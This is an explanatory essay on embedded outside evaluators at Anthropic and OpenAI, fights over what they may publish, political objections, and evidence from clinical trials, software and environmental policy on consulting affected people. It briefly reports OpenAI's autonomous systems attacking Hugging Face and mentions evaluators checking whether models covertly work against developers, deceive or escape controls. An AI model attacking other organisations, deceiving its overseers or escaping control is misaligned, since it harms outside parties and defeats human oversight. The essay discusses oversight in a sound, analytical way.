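In late 2026 the two companies gave some outsiders much closer access than a workshop or survey allows. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

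Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access on 12 September. The promise came after the public learned how OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent evaluators. Public alarm, a rival's promise and government pressure all came before OpenAI's programme, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

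Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

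OpenAI announced four groups of assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table summarises their tasks, based mostly on the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
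| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The internal workings of models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model from that run, and records of what it did |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs |

Some outside evaluators have been given substantial access to AI companies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, or about two years of work for one person. Someone testing a finished model from outside can see that it lied, for example, but may not be able to tell whether its training rewarded lying. An evaluator with the training records can look for the cause before the model is released.

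But OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its six weeks of access are "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they can see anything beyond what the two sides agreed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

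That restriction matters because staff often raise warnings in conversations. The public learned what Meta's safety staff had said about romantic chatbots through internal messages filed in a lawsuit. An assessor who sees only test results might conclude that nobody had noticed a problem, even if an employee had raised it and been overruled.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily starting with capable assessors, but that it has not kept Altman's promise. He also doubts that Goodfire's role counts as outside scrutiny, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

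All of this is what Kallina and colleagues call expert involvement. The evaluators know how models deceive and how to test safeguards, but under the published terms, none of them is responsible for representing people who are affected by a model without using it. A METR team could therefore work at the chatbot company for a year without learning about some of the risks to these people, such as how stalkers locate them.

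### Who controls what the evaluators publish

A company's managers may act on an evaluator's report because of its findings or because they expect the public to read it. That expectation depends on the right to publish, which the companies and evaluators spent much of the autumn negotiating.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication. They feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a competitor. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI set out for assessors in September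 included giving the company time to fix a problem before anyone published it. This is common practice for security flaws, where early publication could help an attacker.

Under the terms Anthropic announced two days after the Reuters report, it cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. The first big test of these terms came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

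Readers know this only because METR had negotiated the right to tell them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table keeps readers from mistaking a censored report for a complete one, but they still have to trust METR on conclusions they cannot check. That requires a lot of trust here, because METR acknowledges that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

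OpenAI's terms are tighter in some respects. Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Both groups can disclose how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

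Transluce will also give an uncensored report to the safety committee of the board that oversees OpenAI. If Transluce found a serious fault in an unreleased model, the committee could act before the model's release. Outsiders might never hear about the fault, so they would struggle to tell a programme that worked from one that found nothing.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that evidence should be public wherever possible (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against established rules, but an AI evaluator often has to rely on judgement. Other researchers cannot correct a mistaken judgement without seeing what it was based on.

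### David Sacks and the "new trust-and-safety layer"

The most prominent political objection came from David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was previously Trump's chief adviser on AI. In *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*, posted on X on 18 September, Sacks (2026) argued that social media companies had created trust and safety teams to censor conservatives and dissidents, with help from left-wing organisations. He said the new plan was to place "unfireable EA minders" inside every AI company. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members worry about catastrophe from AI. Sacks predicted that whenever these evaluators did not get their way, they would tell the press that the company was endangering humanity.

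The history is wrong in one respect, because companies such as eBay had trust and safety teams long before the disputes over Russia and Covid that Sacks mentions. The comparison is also loose, since a platform's trust and safety staff decide what users may post, while METR and Apollo Research study whether models deceive people or escape controls and have no authority over what a chatbot says about politics.

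Sacks's point about influence is harder to dismiss. An evaluator without a veto can still have influence if its report can cause a scandal, and NPR reports that METR's findings about Anthropic led some people to call for new regulation. Voters did not elect METR and cannot remove it, but the same is true of Anthropic, and a company that could silence any evaluator it disliked would face little scrutiny.

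The concern about personal ties also has some basis. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, published the same day as Sacks's post, that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR responded that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended and that METR takes no money from leading AI developers. Companies and safety officials added that the field has always been small, so people with the necessary skills tend to know each other. These responses address money and timing better than they address friendship, which can make an investigator lenient even without payment.

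Gyges considers the same ties and reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Sacks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people to monitor Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away whatever authority METR has. On this view, embedded evaluators are too weak to control a company, and the danger is that they will make it look better supervised than it is.

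Gyges's description fits the agreements that followed better than the word "unfireable" does. Transluce's agreement lasts six weeks, and OpenAI decides who takes part and what they see. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors does not hold on this point, because those supervisors answer to a government and a bank cannot dismiss them.

A few days before the post, Sacks called standards for transparency and auditing a good idea, provided that the auditors were truly independent of AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. That condition is close to what Gyges wants. An auditor with legal powers, public funding and a duty to publish would partly satisfy both, but creating one would require legislation, and Sacks has opposed making companies seek official approval for their models.

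*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue a company whose product injures them. Stricter European liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability gives affected non-users leverage that consultation rarely does, because a company that ignores them may have to pay damages. But it works only for people who can show what caused the harm. For example, someone whose former partner turns up at their door would first have to discover that a chatbot had supplied the address.

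## Does involving the people affected change outcomes in other fields?

Hardly anyone has tested whether AI systems do less harm when developers consult the people affected. Medical researchers, software developers and environmental agencies have consulted the people their work affects for decades, and reviewers have compared the results across dozens or hundreds of projects. Most of these comparisons measured outcomes other than harm, such as how many patients joined a trial or how satisfied users were with a program.

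### Patients and clinical trials

Clinical trials often fail to attract enough patients. In one large British funding programme, only 56 per cent of trials recruit as many as they originally planned. Researchers therefore ask patients or members of the public to help, for example by rewriting the leaflet that explains the trial. In *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention*, Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018) looked for every study that had compared trials with and without such help, either on recruitment or on the share of patients who stayed. They found 26 studies and could combine the recruitment results of 19, which covered 178,921 people.

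The most reliable evidence comes from seven studies that chose at random who received materials or invitations that patients or lay people had worked on. On average, involvement multiplied the odds of enrolling (the number who join divided by the number who don't) by 1.16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.34. If 100 out of 1,000 patients would normally enrol, involvement would add about 14 more, with a plausible range of 1 to 30.

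Patient involvement may not fully account for those 14 patients, because most of the randomised studies changed other things at the same time, such as hiring a graphic designer or adding a video. Only one tested involvement alone, by having a group of Gulf War veterans edit an information sheet, and it found no significant effect on enrolment. Only one of the seven studies showed a clear effect by itself, and it held recruitment sessions in churches and sent a letter from a prominent local African-American man.

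Adding 12 non-randomised studies raised the average odds ratio to 1.87 (1.25 to 2.80), but Crocker and colleagues judged all 12 to be at serious or critical risk of bias. The results also varied so widely that the expected odds ratio in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.36, which would mean far fewer recruits, to 9.86.

The two most extreme results came from diabetes studies that worked with churches. In Arizona, Catholic church partners suggested ways to recruit Mexican-American participants and helped recruit them, and the odds of enrolling were 13 times as high as with the researchers' own methods. In Michigan, churches recruited African-Americans with diabetes, and the odds of enrolling were less than half those with recruitment through the health system. The Michigan researchers suggested that people did not want their congregation to know about their illness, a problem that a member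 with diabetes might have warned them about.

Crocker and colleagues found some support for this in the combined results. The odds ratio was 3.14 (1.89 to 5.22) when at least one of the people involved had experience of the illness, as a patient or a carer, compared with 1.07 (0.74 to 1.53), or almost no effect, when nobody did. The difference was statistically significant, but nobody had randomly assigned trials to involve people with that experience. Research teams that seek them out may also be better at recruiting in other ways.

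The evidence on keeping patients in a trial is much weaker. The randomised studies again gave an average odds ratio of 1.16, but with an interval from 0.33 to 4.14, so involvement could have greatly improved retention or greatly reduced it. The only project designed specifically to keep people in a trial gave participants a trained adviser from their own community, and their odds of attending every follow-up visit rose by a factor of 2.5.

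Higher enrolment does not necessarily make patients better off. A more persuasive leaflet could draw them into a trial that is not worth joining, and Crocker and colleagues acknowledge that some patients may feel coerced. They also found no study that measured how recruitment changed when patients helped choose a trial's question or design the trial. Patients consulted that early sometimes convince researchers to abandon the idea. This may be the most useful thing they can do, but recruitment figures cannot include it because an abandoned trial has no enrolment rate.

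### Users and software

Software researchers have asked more broadly whether a system is more likely to succeed if its future users take part in building it. *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (Bano and Zowghi, 2014) covers 87 studies published between 1980 and 2012. In its results section, 59 studies found that involvement helped, 7 found that it did harm and 21 were inconclusive. The abstract gives the split as 52, 12 and 23 without explaining the difference. An earlier conference version, *User involvement in software development and system success*, has the same figures as the results section. Most studies were positive on either count, compared with only 36 and 37 per cent in two older reviews, which covered 1959 to 1981 and 1982 to 1992.

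*Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success* (Abelein and Paech, 2013) counted the results of 50 studies that correlated how a system was developed, usually including how far users participated, with how successful it was. Forty-seven of them reported only positive correlations, but this count treats a tiny correlation the same as a large one. *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (He and King, 2008) combined the results of 82 studies and concluded that participation was "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". It had more effect on people's attitudes and behaviour than on productivity.

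That pattern is a reason for caution, because the most common measure of success in this research is user satisfaction. People who helped design a program may like it more because they helped, even if it works no better than one designed without them.

Another problem is that well-run projects may be more likely both to involve users and to succeed. Suppose that 50 software projects have good managers and 50 have bad ones. The good managers involve users in 40 of their projects and the bad managers in 10. Whether or not users are involved, 80 per cent of the well-managed projects succeed and 40 per cent of the badly managed ones do. Then 36 of the 50 projects that involve users will succeed (72 per cent), compared with 24 of the 50 that don't (48 per cent). Involving users will seem to raise the success rate by half, even though it has no effect in this example.

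The bias can also make user involvement look less effective than it is, if managers bring in users only when a project is already in trouble. It is hard to separate these explanations using surveys, the most common method in Bano and Zowghi's collection. About two-thirds of the surveys were positive, compared with 40 per cent of the case studies, which usually examine a project in more depth.

Experiments avoid much of this problem. In *Effects of the User Participation Process and Task Meaningfulness*, people helped develop a screen for entering payroll data, and the researchers led some of them to expect to use it soon. Those people were more committed to the task, performed better and felt more control over the decisions. This is good evidence that having a stake in the result changes how people take part, but it does not show that companies end up with better software.

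Bano and Zowghi found no convincing evidence that users contribute most at the beginning of a software project, when the team is working out what the system should do. Many software researchers believe this, but no study had compared the stages properly. Bano and Zowghi's review is also of limited help with people who are affected by software but don't use it. They deliberately left the word "stakeholder" out of their search because not all stakeholders use the software.

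### Residents and environmental decisions

Research on environmental decisions comes closer to the problem of affected non-users, because people who live near a factory or a river bear the consequences of a decision without operating anything. Three American government agencies asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether public participation works and under what conditions. The council's panel published its answer in the 2008 report *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making*.

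The panel concluded that participation improves both the quality and the legitimacy of decisions "when done well". RCFP's *Research Council* (2008), a short notice of the findings, also quotes the panel's warning that participation done badly "has done more harm than good". Delays from consulting the public tend to be worth it, according to a summary of the panel's report by SEJ, an association of environmental journalists.

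Two of the panel's conditions concern power. FAS's *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking* quotes the panel as saying that agencies need a "commitment to use the process to inform their actions", and that the power to define the questions is critical. For example, if an agency asks residents only where on a site to put an incinerator, the residents may improve the layout but never get to discuss whether the town needs an incinerator.

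The panel also valued residents' knowledge. *Report Finds Public Participation Improves Policy* quotes the panel's chair, Thomas Dietz, as saying that science often has to be applied "to a very local context", so "local knowledge is essential".

Newig, Kochskämper and colleagues (2017), in *Can participation improve environmental governance?*, compared three cases of water management in Europe. The process with two-way discussion, good facilitation and voluntary commitments from participants produced the best plans and the best record of carrying them out. Three cases are too few to show which of these features mattered.

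A much larger comparison covers 305 environmental decisions in 22 Western democracies. The researchers recorded how intensively participants and organisers communicated, how far participants could shape the decision, and how fully the various interest groups took part. All three were related to the strength of the environmental provisions in the resulting plan, agreement or permit. Participants' power over the decision was the most consistent predictor. More intensive communication went with stronger conservation measures, but not with stronger environmental health measures.

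An agency that cares about a river may both share power with residents and write strict rules, so sharing power could look effective even if the agency's goals explain the result. The researchers adjusted for those goals and still found an effect. But in an earlier analysis of 307 cases, the correlations between participation and environmental results largely disappeared after a similar adjustment, so the finding seems to depend partly on how researchers do the analysis.

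Another analysis of this kind found that how much participants learned had no significant effect on environmental results once the researchers controlled for the process and the setting. This is surprising if participation works mainly by supplying knowledge, as Dietz's remark suggests. However, a good process may work partly through learning, in which case controlling for the process would hide learning's effect.

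The 305-case comparison measured what the documents required, not whether the water became cleaner. A similar study of chatbot companies would record whether a company adopted a stricter rule without checking how its chatbot behaved.

### Do the same conditions apply to AI?

Relevant experience is the condition that carries over most easily to AI development, at least for harms that are already known. Researchers running a diabetes trial know to ask people with diabetes, and a chatbot company worried about stalking can contact survivors through refuges. This isn't possible for a harm that hasn't been discovered, because nobody yet knows who the victims are.

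The medical evidence also suggests professionals are an imperfect substitute for people with direct experience. Crocker and colleagues counted doctors' and researchers' input as patient involvement only if they had the illness themselves. Most of OpenAI's work with clinicians on distressed users would probably not count as involvement by that definition. The clinicians may still have been the right people to judge a reply to someone in a psychotic episode, but the odds ratio of 3.14 does not measure their contribution.

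Most of the evidence for giving people a real chance to change the decision comes from environmental policy. In the medical research, studies with patients as full members of the research team did not recruit significantly better than studies where patients gave advice once, but there were too few studies to rule out a difference. Sharing power is also simpler for a permit, which covers one site and a fairly obvious set of neighbours, than for a general-purpose model. The chatbot company could come closest to the permit case by sharing power over one narrow decision, such as its rule on home addresses.

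A developer that shares power would have to choose whom to share it with. In the 305-case comparison, participants' views on the environment also strongly predicted the result. Sharing power with debt collectors, for example, might loosen the address rule.

There is surprisingly little evidence that consulting people early works better, given how often it is recommended. Neither the medical nor the software review could show that one stage was better than another. Timing may still matter, since the medical studies did not cover the earliest decisions and the software studies did not compare stages. For AI, the case for consulting early rests more on the difficulty of removing knowledge from a trained model than on results in other fields.

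Another difference could make these findings too optimistic for AI. In all three fields, organisers often need the cooperation of the people they consult. Patients have to enrol, employees have to use the new software, and farmers may have to change how they treat a river. Consultation can improve results by making people more willing to cooperate, even if they contribute no new ideas. *Public involvement usually leads to better environmental decision making* (2008) reports that the council's panel gave this as one of the benefits, since people who see a decision as legitimate make it easier to carry out.

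A chatbot can succeed without the cooperation of non-users it affects, such as a person hiding from a former partner. Consulting them can reduce harm only if the company learns something and acts on it, or gives up some control. Evidence that participants became more satisfied or more willing to take part is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to these non-users.

The size of the affected group matters too. An Australian trial of vitamin D asked participants to bring a friend to a morning tea. The friends were relatively likely to enrol, but the invitations reached only 200 people and brought in 2.2 per cent of the participants, while letters to 21,400 women brought in 70.3 per cent. Similarly, a chatbot company that works closely with one refuge may learn a lot about the women there but very little about victims in other countries.

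AI companies can run large experiments more quickly than medical researchers can. Detecting an increase from 100 to 114 recruits per 1,000 takes about 7,500 people in each group, by the usual statistical standards. A medical trial may need years to recruit close to that many patients, but a popular chatbot has that many users within minutes.

If the chatbot company tests a warning on people who ask for home addresses, it could follow the leaflet studies and compare a version written by its staff with one that survivors helped revise. To isolate the survivors' contribution, it should give the staff the same amount of time to revise their version.
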